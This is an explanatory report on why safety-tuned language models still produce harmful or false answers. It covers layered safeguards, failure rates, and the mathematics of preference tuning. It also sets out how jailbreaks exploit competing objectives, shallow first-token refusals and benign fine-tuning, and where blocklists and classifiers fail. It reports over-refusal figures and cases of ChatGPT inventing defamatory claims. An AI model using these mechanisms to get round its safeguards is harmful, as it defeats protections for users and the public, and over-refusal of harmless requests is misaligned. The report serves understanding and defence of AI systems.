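# Harmful and False Outputs That Remain in Safety-Tuned Language Models

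## What safeguards do chatbots have, and what counts as a failure?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers train these models further to refuse harmful requests, and they add filters and account checks to the finished product. Harmful and false answers still get through, and the published figures on how often can seem contradictory. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on its models of that summer, estimates about 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 in ordinary use. In spring 2026, testers from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, tried to get attack plans out of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and got usable ones from all four, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026).

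Both results can be true because they measure different things. OpenAI estimated how often a rule-breaking reply turns up among all replies, and most users ask about homework, recipes or code. GAO's testers wanted a harmful answer, ran into the safeguards each time and kept trying until they got one. We can't use OpenAI's estimate to predict how a persistent person will fare, or GAO's result to predict how often an ordinary user will get a harmful reply.

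### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks which cleaning products they should never mix. The answer helps people avoid accidents at home, but someone could use the same information to make a poisonous gas.

The answer starts in the pretrained model, the product of the first and largest stage of training. In this stage, the model learns only to predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of documents, which includes safety leaflets and much else that people have written about poisons. Because it only continues text, the pretrained model might follow the question with a sensible paragraph or with six more quiz questions. The only safeguard available at this stage is the choice of documents. OpenAI uses classifiers, models that sort content into categories, to keep out some harmful material, including sexual content involving minors. Chemistry textbooks stay in because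 the model needs them to be useful to chemists.

Everything after that is post-training. In instruction training, the developer shows the model many requests paired with good replies, and the model shifts from continuing text to answering. Some of those replies are refusals, so the model also starts learning to decline requests. In preference tuning, the model produces several answers, people or other models rate them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. This is meant to address problems that a fixed set of examples cannot cover, such as replies that are accurate but reckless. OpenAI's recent models also learn, by trial and reward, to reason at length before they answer, and the company says this reasoning helps them follow its policies. After post-training, a safety-tuned model should list the dangerous pairs of products, advise opening a window, and decline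 to go on if the user asks how to fill a room with the gas.

The operator of a chatbot product puts its own instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's messages. A supermarket that builds a shopping assistant on another company's model might use the system prompt to limit the assistant to groceries and cleaning. This safeguard is meant to keep the chatbot within the product's purpose and add rules that the general training lacks, and the operator can change it without retraining the model. OpenAI trains its models to follow the system prompt over the user's requests when the two conflict. Because the system prompt is only text that the model reads, it is only as reliable as that training.

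Filters work outside the model, checking what the user sends and what the model returns. The simplest is the blocklist, a fixed list of words, names or topics that trigger a block. Another is hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of a file with the fingerprints of known illegal images. OpenAI listed both in an October 2025 overview of its safeguards. Neither would flag the cleaning question unless the blocklist included "bleach".

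Output classifiers make finer distinctions. On GPT-5.6, a fast classifier checks every conversation, but only for whether it concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. The cleaning question might well trigger it. A second, slower model would then compare the reply with a written classification of threats and block it if it fell into a high-risk class. A list of household hazards should pass this check without the user noticing anything. For Sol and Terra, the two more capable models in the family, OpenAI added detectors that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests that the model is about to write something harmful, the text stops appearing on the screen until a separate check either blocks the reply or lets it continue. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from these classifiers, with the aim that a request that gets past one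 should not get past the other for the same reason.

The last layer of safeguards deals mainly with users rather than individual replies. Automated systems search for patterns across a user's conversations, because forty questions about cleaning products, each a little closer to a weapon, may be a warning sign even if one such question is not. OpenAI can then restrict what the account may do, invite its owner to apply for a programme for vetted professionals, or suspend or ban the account. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their own users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without affecting the app's other users. These measures limit how many more answers the person gets, but they can't take back answers already given.

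OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) calls such layering "defense in depth", and others share this approach. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) gives a similar list from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency: human feedback to reinforce the safeguards, filtering of what users type, and separate AI systems to detect attacks. The institute has also found that nobody can fully secure an AI system.

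The layers do not cover every harm equally. OpenAI built the two-stage monitor on GPT-5.6 for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, the areas where it fears the most severe damage. The monitor will not catch a slur against an ethnic group, which falls outside those areas, so preventing one depends much more on the model's own training. None of the filters described above checks whether a reply is true.

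### Three kinds of failure

GAO considers content harmful if it helps people build weapons, commit crimes or hurt themselves. It also counts deepfakes, other damaging material, and harm by omission, such as when a chatbot fails to discourage a user's interest in self-harm. Three kinds of failure are enough to interpret test results.

Hateful content attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group. As a harmless example, suppose a user asks for a joke about left-handed people, and the chatbot replies that left-handers are clumsy by nature and that no employer should trust one with scissors. The same reply about a religious or ethnic group would break the rules of most large developers. It would be a failure no matter who read it, because the words themselves are demeaning.

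Dangerous assistance is help that makes it easier to do serious harm. A mild example is a chatbot giving a workable plan to a user who says he wants to get into his neighbour's locked garden shed. The reply may be polite, but the danger depends on whether the plan would work and who is asking. The chatbot usually cannot check who is asking, and a locksmith might need the same instructions for legitimate work.

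Unlike other failures, false content can appear in response to an innocent request that the chatbot has no reason to refuse. For example, a user asks when the village library opened, and the chatbot confidently answers "1911" with no basis. This is a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact when nobody asked it to invent one. A short story about a library that opened in 1911 is not a failure, because the user wanted fiction.

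Testers judge falsehood against the facts, but they usually judge the other two kinds against a policy, a document in which the developer sets out what its models may and may not produce. OpenAI's cybersecurity policy, for instance, allows teaching, debugging and human-led searches for flaws in code. It forbids building malware to spread indiscriminately and running long automated attacks on other people's live systems. Companies set different limits, so a reply that violates one company's policy may be allowed by another's. In 2025 xAI gave Grok a companion character that would hold sexually explicit conversations with adults, while Anthropic's usage policy prohibited such conversations for Claude.

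Policies also change within a single company. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI merged its tests for hate and harassment and renamed its "violence" category "gore". The company warns that readers should generally not compare scores from different reports, because policies, graders and test sets change. GAO's testers instead judged whether the plans were feasible, using experts and their own research.

Under most such policies, a refusal counts as a success, and so does a partial answer that omits the dangerous part. OpenAI's main measure, "not_unsafe", checks only that the reply contains nothing the policy disallows. OpenAI used to train its models either to help as fully as possible or to refuse outright. According to its GPT-5 report, this worked for openly malicious requests but was unreliable when a prompt left the user's purpose unclear. The company now trains its models to give as much help as the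 policy permits, an approach it calls safe completions.

If refusal always counts as success, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Developers therefore also measure over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking legitimate requests. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking replied safely to 96.1% of the most severe requests, compared with 94.3% for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused about 30% of harmless biology requests, compared with about 1% for Sol. By September 2026, OpenAI was presenting the two measures together, reporting in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model had improved both at responding safely to unsafe requests and at not refusing harmless ones.

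Partial answers are harder to classify as successes or failures than refusals are. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, gave an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra a set of tasks that amounted to getting a dangerous genetic sequence past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then went on helping. This lowers the direct risk, but it is a doubtful success because the same help could carry over to the dangerous sequence.

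### Four rates

The share of replies that fail depends on the prompts. Four such rates appear in the literature, and readers easily confuse them.

Prevalence, or the rate in ordinary use, is the share of all replies that break a stated policy. It depends on both the model's behaviour and what users ask for. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 1,000 asks for harassment and the model complies with one in ten of those requests. The prevalence is then 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 10 in 100,000, leaving aside any abuse that nobody asked for. If half of those users stopped asking, the prevalence would halve even though the model was just as compliant as before.

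The rate of compliance with plain harmful requests measures only the second factor, the one in ten. Testers ask directly for something the policy forbids, without disguise or persistence, and count how often the model complies. This rate comes closest to what a careless or impulsive user would encounter.

A challenging-prompt benchmark consists of cases chosen because earlier models had failed on them. OpenAI builds its main benchmarks for disallowed content this way, from real conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and it states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Although the conversations are real, anyone who treats such a score as the failure rate in ordinary use will overstate the problem many times over.

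A determined attacker keeps trying after the first refusal. Testers report an attack success rate, which may be the share of attempts that obtained a harmful answer or the share of harmful goals eventually reached. These two figures can differ widely. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so the rate means little without the number of tries. OpenAI publishes the opposite measure, a "defender success rate", and expects it to vary more as the attacker's budget grows. Some testers also measure effort. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, compares models by how much expert work a jailbreak took. A jailbreak is an input designed to get a model to give help it was trained to refuse.

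The rate of false statements depends on how testers count them. They can count the replies that contain any error or the individual claims that are wrong. Under the first method, a long answer has more chances to fail than a short one. OpenAI reports how often a reply contains any error and how often it repeats the particular error that a user had complained about. It tests on conversations that users had flagged as wrong, so these too are hard cases, and the results don't show how often errors occur in the average chat.

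OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers challenging prompts, jailbreaks and hallucinations under separate headings. The results are best read separately because they have different denominators, so an average would be meaningless.

### The model alone and the whole product

Evaluators can measure any of the four rates on the model alone or on the complete product. Model-level results cover what the model writes with the outer filters switched off, while system-level results cover what a user would receive with filters and account checks running. OpenAI tests for disallowed content at model level, reasoning that the model's own behaviour should meet the standard before other safeguards are applied. Its jailbreak tests also run without the full set of production safeguards.

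Refusal rates can differ by nearly 100 percentage points depending on which safeguards are on. SecureBio ran the DNA-screening tasks on several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared the same underlying model. A version without any biological safeguards refused none of the requests, the early version with safety training but with the biological filters switched off refused 2.1%, and a version with the production safeguards on refused all of them. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request on these tasks through training alone. Safety training had therefore almost stopped producing refusals on these tasks, but no user of the finished product could have noticed, because the filters still blocked the requests. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even with the filters off.

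Either figure is misleading when quoted alone, since the 2.1% suggests the product has no protection and the 100% suggests nothing is wrong with it. SecureBio cares about the lower figure because an attacker may get past the filters, and OpenAI may switch them off for approved researchers, leaving only the model's training as a safeguard.

The two findings at the start of this section also come from different levels. OpenAI's low harassment figure estimates what the model writes before any filtering, while GAO's testers used the complete products, with safeguards that included account suspensions. Filters therefore cannot explain why OpenAI's figure is lower. The difference comes from the subject matter and, above all, from how hard the person was trying to get a harmful answer.

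A system-level result applies only to the configuration tested, at the time it was tested. OpenAI sets tighter limits on sexual content and gore for users it believes are under 18, and looser limits on some biology and security work for people it has vetted. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, cannot promise a system-level result because whoever runs a copy decides whether to use filters.

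## Why does preference tuning leave harmful answers possible?

Preference tuning changes how likely a model is to give each possible answer. It makes harmful answers rarer, but its standard form does not make them impossible, and an answer that is rare after one prompt may be common after another. This would be true even if the raters never made a mistake, because of what the training optimises.

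### From comparisons to a tuned model

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, is a well-documented early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes its three training steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good replies to sample requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those replies. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each request, and the team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a request and an answer and returns a single score. Finally, the language model answered requests from a set of about 31,000, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted it so that its answers scored higher.

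To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that links the scores of two answers, r(A) and r(B), to the chance that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The reward model uses only the gap between two answers' scores to predict which one a rater will prefer. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a one-point gap gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a four-point gap gives it a 98% chance. Training sets the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. The resulting predictions are imprecise. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted the others' choices about 70% of the time. The score also measures only what raters like, so a confident falsehood can score well.

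If the model chased the score without limit, it would drift towards odd text that the reward model had never seen and might score wrongly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, and the training maximises

average reward − β × drift from the starting model

The starting model is the one from the imitation step. Drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalised. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the model close to the text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. They also show that developers can drop the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons. Their method, DPO, optimises the same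 objective, so it shares the property described next.

### What the optimum leaves behind

For any request, the best possible trade-off between reward and drift has a simple form:

tuned probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". After the multiplication, all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A low reward makes the multiplier small, but exp(reward/β) is above zero for any finite reward, so the tuned model can still give any answer the starting model could.

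Suppose a model has only two possible answers to a request, a harmful one and a refusal. Let β be 1, and let the harmful answer score four points lower, which means that raters would choose the refusal about 98 times in 100. Tuning multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by exp(−4), or about 1/55. If that answer had a 20% probability before tuning, its odds fall from 0.25 to about 0.0046, a probability of about 0.5%.

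Suppose the same request follows other text that makes the harmful answer a natural continuation, so that the starting model would have given it 98% of the time, or at odds of 49 to 1. Tuning cuts the odds by the same factor as in the first context, to about 0.9 to 1, which leaves the harmful answer with a probability of 47%. A developer who tested only the first context would find about one harmful answer in 200 and might think the model is safe.

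Lowering β to 0.5 reduces the two results to about 0.008% and 1.6%. But a lower β also weakens the penalty for drifting from the original model, so tuning moves the model further toward answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

The example can overstate the risk of a harmful answer because it keeps the four-point gap fixed, whereas a good reward model might score the harmful answer even lower in the second context. It can also understate the risk because it assumes that training reaches the optimum. Real training only approaches the optimum, and does so on average over the requests in the training set, so the formula guarantees nothing for a request unlike any of those. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) treats the general problem and derives a limit that holds for a given reward and starting model, whichever algorithm the developer uses.

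The first toxicity results showed that a model's toxicity depends heavily on its prompt. The usual test was *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a collection of about 99,000 text openings for a model to continue, of which about 22,000 are themselves toxic. Over 25 continuations of each opening, GPT-3 produced toxic text at least once for half of the harmless openings and 87% of the toxic ones. When Ouyang and colleagues told GPT-3 and InstructGPT to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs. Without that instruction, the two models were about equally toxic. When asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more toxic outputs than GPT-3 because it had become better at following instructions. The team had deliberately prioritized helpfulness in training and left refusals for later work.

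A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on the same collection, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5, and was 82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content. Part of the improvement came from a second source of reward, in which GPT-4 classifiers checked answers against a written rubric and rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing innocent ones. The InstructGPT and GPT-4 percentages are not directly comparable, because Ouyang and colleagues used an unusually large share of toxic openings and counted differently. OpenAI concluded at the time that its training made bad behaviour harder to elicit, "but doing so is still possible".

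### Conflicting goals and uneven coverage

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails, one of which they call competing objectives. A chatbot has learned to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe. These goals seldom clash, but someone can word a request so that a refusal would be an implausible continuation or would break an instruction that looks harmless. Safety then has to outweigh the other two goals, and sometimes it doesn't. In the worked example, the refusal would lose points for being unhelpful, shrinking the four-point gap. Developers cannot fix this by raising the reward for refusing everywhere, because that produces over-refusal.

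The other reason is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more subjects, languages and formats than safety training does, so a model may understand a harmful request in a form in which it has never learned to refuse. InstructGPT showed that helpfulness can generalise well beyond the training examples. More than 96% of its training data was in English, yet it could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. Wei and colleagues argue that refusals need not generalise as far.

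To test the two ideas, the researchers used them to design new jailbreaks for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. One set of 32 harmful requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, so the companies had already trained against requests of this kind. A second set contained 317 requests that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 both refused when asked without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks worked on all 32 requests in the first set and on more than 96% of the requests overall. In one control, the researchers reversed the part of the prompt that was supposed to create the conflict and left the rest unchanged, and GPT-4 then gave none of the answers it was trained to withhold.

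This is better evidence than an explanation fitted to known jailbreaks, because Wei and colleagues started with the theory and derived the attacks from it. The evidence is still limited, because they counted any on-topic reply as a success, even if it was inaccurate, and all three models date from early 2023.

They also claim that making models larger will not solve the problem by itself. Competing objectives come from what developers train for, which stays the same as models grow. Mismatched generalisation could get worse, since a more capable model understands more kinds of input that its safety training did not cover. They conclude that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, or attackers will exploit abilities that the safeguards cannot handle.

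### Safety in the first few words

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. On a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

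Much of the protection from safety training comes from the opening words of a refusal. Qi and colleagues took the pretrained versions of two models, which had no safety training, and started their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Google's Gemma. In ordinary text, people who begin with an apology seldom go on to give instructions, so a model trained only on such text already makes instructions unlikely after an apology. Safety training can therefore succeed by making the apology likely and changing little else. When the researchers compared the probabilities that the safety-tuned and pretrained models gave to each token of harmful answers, the differences were largest at the start.

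A test may miss a harmful answer that a model can still produce, because training can make the whole answer rare by suppressing only its opening. The probability of the whole answer is the probability of its opening times the probability of the rest, given that opening. Suppose training cuts the probability of the opening from 20% to 0.1% but leaves that of the rest at 90%. The probability of the whole answer falls from 18% to 0.09%, but if the model does begin the answer, it still has a 90% chance of finishing it. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57% when given the first 40.

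They give two reasons why training mainly affects the opening of an answer. First, people who write example replies do not begin with dangerous instructions and then switch to a refusal, so the model never sees how to recover from a harmful opening. Second, reinforcement learning scores the model on its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening for the reward model to penalize. The formula for the optimal tuned model also allows training to leave later text unchanged. If every answer with a certain harmful opening gets the same low score however it continues, the score cancels out after that opening, and the tuned model continues exactly as the starting model would have.

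Qi and colleagues partly fixed this weakness by training Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 artificial examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then switches to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. The 42% fell to 2.8% and the 57% to 4.5%, while general quality dropped slightly. On two other kinds of attack, success rates on the same benchmark fell from 36.5% to 18.4% and from 54.9% to 11.3%. Shallow training therefore explains much of the vulnerability to those attacks, but some of it remains after the fix.

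According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal signs of harmful text grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, but researchers see them well only if they insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a form of DPO that presents the training examples in stages. Across three models, this method suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO, and the advantage held between the 20th and the 100th token, where the effect of ordinary training has usually faded.

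### A theorem about prompts

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, there is always a prompt that brings out the bad behaviour. They treat a model as a mixture of an ill-behaved source of text, with a small weight α, and a well-behaved source, with the remaining weight. Each sentence of a prompt shifts the weights towards whichever source was more likely to produce it, much as evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses.

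Write d for the distinguishability of the two sources, meaning that each sentence typical of the ill-behaved source multiplies its odds by about exp(d). After n such sentences, the odds have grown from roughly α to roughly α × exp(d × n). However small α is, a long enough prompt makes the ill-behaved source dominate. The theorem puts the sufficient length, in sentences, at

[log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4] / d

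where ε is how close the model's average behaviour must come to that of the ill-behaved source. The logarithm is bad news for the developer. If training makes α a thousand times smaller, the numerator grows by only about 7, and with d at 5 the attacker needs one or two more sentences.

Wolf and colleagues estimated these quantities for Llama models on traits such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. They put log(1/α) between 18 and 30, which makes α somewhere between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion, and d between 5 and 20. For the chat version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, they calculated that a prompt of about three sentences should be enough to elicit the bad behaviour, and the model did start to show it at about that length. They also found that d was about five times higher in the tuned model than in the pretrained one, and conjecture that tuning may make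 bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish from other behaviour.

This result depends on several assumptions. The ill-behaved source must have some weight, however tiny. It must behave badly after every possible prompt and stay distinguishable from the well-behaved source however long the text becomes. The model's parameters must be fixed, with nothing adjusting its internal activity as it writes, and the attacker must be able to use a long enough prompt. The theorem does not apply if a developer removes a behaviour altogether, limits prompt length or steers the model's internal activity during use. It also does not apply to a product in which a separate filter blocks the answer, because it covers only the model.

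Removing a behaviour altogether is hard in practice because a language model gives every token a nonzero probability. The theorem's more doubtful assumption is that a real model contains a separable source that is bad in all contexts. Wolf and colleagues could not extract one and used specially trained models instead. Their experiments also concerned attitudes, which a model can display in any sentence, whereas a correct recipe for a weapon requires knowledge, and no prompt can elicit knowledge that the model lacks. The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust any claim that training alone has made a model immune, but it does not show how hard it is to find a working prompt for a given model and harm.

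Other defences make attacks harder but not impossible. In the same framework, the extra text an attacker must write grows roughly in proportion to the length of a protective system prompt. In a conversation, each refusal becomes part of the text the model reads next and makes good behaviour more likely. Generating n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only log n to the numerator of the formula.

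### How harmless training wears refusals down

Many businesses fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on their own examples to suit a particular job. This can weaken refusals even if the examples contain nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. Afterwards, an automated judge gave the worst possible rating to 31.8% of its answers to 330 harmful requests. Adding 250 to 1,000 examples of safe behaviour to the training data lowered this to about 20–22%, still above the original model's rate. Refusals of requests about malware and fraud weakened more than others.

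The size of the effect varies widely. In their 2024 paper on the first few tokens, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on three harmless tasks and measured how often the same kind of harmful request got a harmful answer. They also tried a modified training method that penalises large changes to the first five tokens.

| Training task | Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordinary method | Llama-2-7B-Chat, first tokens protected | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, ordinary method | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, first tokens protected |
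|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting rate) | 1.5% | – | 1.8% | – |
| Summarising dialogues | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Training to summarise dialogues made Llama-2 about 15 times as likely to comply with harmful requests but left Gemma almost unchanged. Protecting the opening tokens prevented most of the damage to Llama-2, which supports the idea that its safety depended on them. Protection reduced performance only slightly on the first two tasks, but Llama-2's accuracy in mathematics was 37.4% with protection, compared with 41.7% without it.

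In the most extreme published case, reported in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), harmful compliance rose from nearly zero to as much as 85.7% after training on 100 harmless examples, while accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%. Earlier researchers had blamed a few unusual examples that conflicted with the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested randomly chosen examples, those that conflicted most with safety, and those that conflicted least, and all three sets did comparable damage.

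They then found that, inside the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusing a harmful request still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying now grew earlier and ended higher. They swapped internal states between the original and fine-tuned models and found that the last layers determine which signal dominates. This suggests that the model still detected the harm, but detecting it no longer led to refusal. Consistent with this, a few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved the rate of harmful answers without retraining. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that models that take spoken input also kept detecting harm after they had stopped refusing.

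If a model still recognizes harmful requests after fine-tuning, restoring its refusals should be easy, and preventing their loss may also be possible. *RefusalGuard* (2026) restricts fine-tuning to avoid changing the internal structure behind refusals. Two models trained this way on mathematics problems kept their refusals much better than with a standard method and remained competitive at mathematics. But such protection may not last through heavy retraining. Guo and colleagues tested two other methods that worked for small amounts of new data but became less effective as the amount grew.

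These percentages are uncertain because fine-tuned models sometimes respond to harmful requests with incoherent text, which automated judges score unreliably, and because the choice of benchmark can change the conclusion. The direction is well established, but a business has to measure the size of the effect for any particular product after its own fine-tuning, because the developer's safety report describes the model before that step.

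### What developers have changed

Most of these experiments used models that are small or several years old, and developers have since changed the training. OpenAI, for example, has trained its recent models to reason about the policy before they answer. This addresses mismatched generalisation, because a rule such as "do not help people make poisons" applies to a request in any language or format, while a set of refused examples covers only similar requests. It also addresses shallow safety, because the model can decide to refuse before it writes the first word of the answer. But the model also generates its reasoning as text, with probabilities that depend on context, so the reasoning can go wrong in the same way. SecureBio's tests of an early GPT-6.2 Astra show that a model's own refusals can still nearly vanish in late 2026.

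OpenAI's safe completions are a response to competing objectives. They reduce the conflict between helpfulness and safety because a partial answer can score well for both. But the model then has the harder task of finding the point at which help becomes dangerous.

Adversarial training takes the inputs on which a model failed, pairs them with good answers and trains on them. OpenAI did a version of this with GPT-4, asking more than 50 outside experts to try to make it fail and using their findings to collect new training data, for instance on requests to make dangerous chemicals. In the worked example, this adds the 98% context to the training set, where the reward model can penalize the harmful answer directly. The method works for the cases people have found and for similar ones. Wei and colleagues succeeded on all 32 requests from the companies' own red-teaming, which suggests that in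 2023 the protection could be limited to inputs very similar to those in training. OpenAI still reports jailbreak resistance as a rate for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

A more radical response is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model learns less of it. This directly targets the starting probability in the formula. Ouyang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which a model trained on filtered documents produced less harmful text but was slightly worse at modelling language. They also cite evidence that efforts to reduce toxicity can make a model worse at handling text from under-represented groups, because crude measures of toxicity flag the ways those groups write.

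The Chinese company Moonshot tried a form of this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the 33% scored by its predecessor, Kimi K3.

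Moonshot may have removed material only from the post-training data, which would partly explain why harmful answers remain. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers from the models' similar size that the new model uses the same pretrained base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. If so, the new model still had whatever the base had learned about attacks. Hacking also draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot was working to improve. Filtering suits knowledge that is rare and has few other uses. It can do much less about skills the developer wants the model to have, or about slurs, which require no special knowledge.

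## What do blocklists and classifiers miss?

Safety training does not prevent every harmful answer, so developers also run separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs. These filters let some harmful text through and block some harmless text, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

### Lists of words and names

Checking a text against a blocklist takes almost no compute, gives the same result every time and needs no training. But because harm depends on meaning and a blocklist matches only spelling, it flags harmless texts that contain listed words and misses harmful texts that don't.

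A sensible blocklist would miss the hateful sentence "Disabled children should not be allowed in public schools" because every word in it is ordinary. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a comparison of language models working as moderators, gives this sentence as an example. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B flagged it, but OLMo-2-7B, which raises few false alarms, did not. Even a filter that evaluates whole sentences can therefore miss hate that contains no slur.

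The opposite error is well documented for C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a large collection of English web pages for training language models. Its creators dropped every page that contained even one word from a public list of "bad" words, originally meant to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that when 100,000 of the removed pages were sorted by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were mainly sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

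The list also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The researchers estimated each page's dialect with a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets. The list was also more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. Some removals were justified. But when the researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages, they judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

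C4's blocklist filtered training data rather than answers, so its mistakes affect users indirectly. African American English made up 0.07% of the pages that remained, and a model trained on them will probably handle that dialect worse. The researchers advise against filtering web text this way. They also note that whether a slur offends can depend on who uses it, which a word list cannot take into account.

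In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT gave an error message and ended the chat whenever certain names came up (Ars Technica, *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, 2024). The names were Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber, Guido Scorza and, until OpenAI unblocked it, David Mayer. They caused no errors in the version OpenAI offers to software developers, so the block was part of the ChatGPT product and not of the model.

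The list may have begun with Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the wrongdoing. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, a law professor, and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. The reasons for the other names are less clear. Ars Technica found that ChatGPT handled the name of another man who had sued OpenAI for defamation normally. OpenAI would not discuss individual cases, but it told reporters that a tool had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. Deccan Herald reports that the tool was meant to protect privacy.

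Blocking a person's name prevents true claims about them as well as false ones, so ChatGPT could no longer tell anyone that Hood was a whistleblower. The block also affects everyone who shares the name. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Someone could also add a blocked name to a web page to stop ChatGPT from processing the page. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* describes the practice in its subtitle as hard-coding blocks to avoid nuisance threats. This may work for a handful of complaints, but no list can cover everyone a model might make false claims about.

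### From a score to a decision

Developers train an output classifier on answers labelled harmful or harmless. The classifier gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the answer is harmful. Developers then choose a threshold, say 0.8, and the system blocks every answer that scores higher. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones.

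A moderation system can let harmful content through even when its classifier recognises it. The social network Bluesky's automatic moderation system applies fixed thresholds to a classifier's scores. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that the system treated harmful posts that narrowly missed a threshold the same as posts with very low scores. The system also did nothing about posts with near-perfect scores in categories that had no rule.

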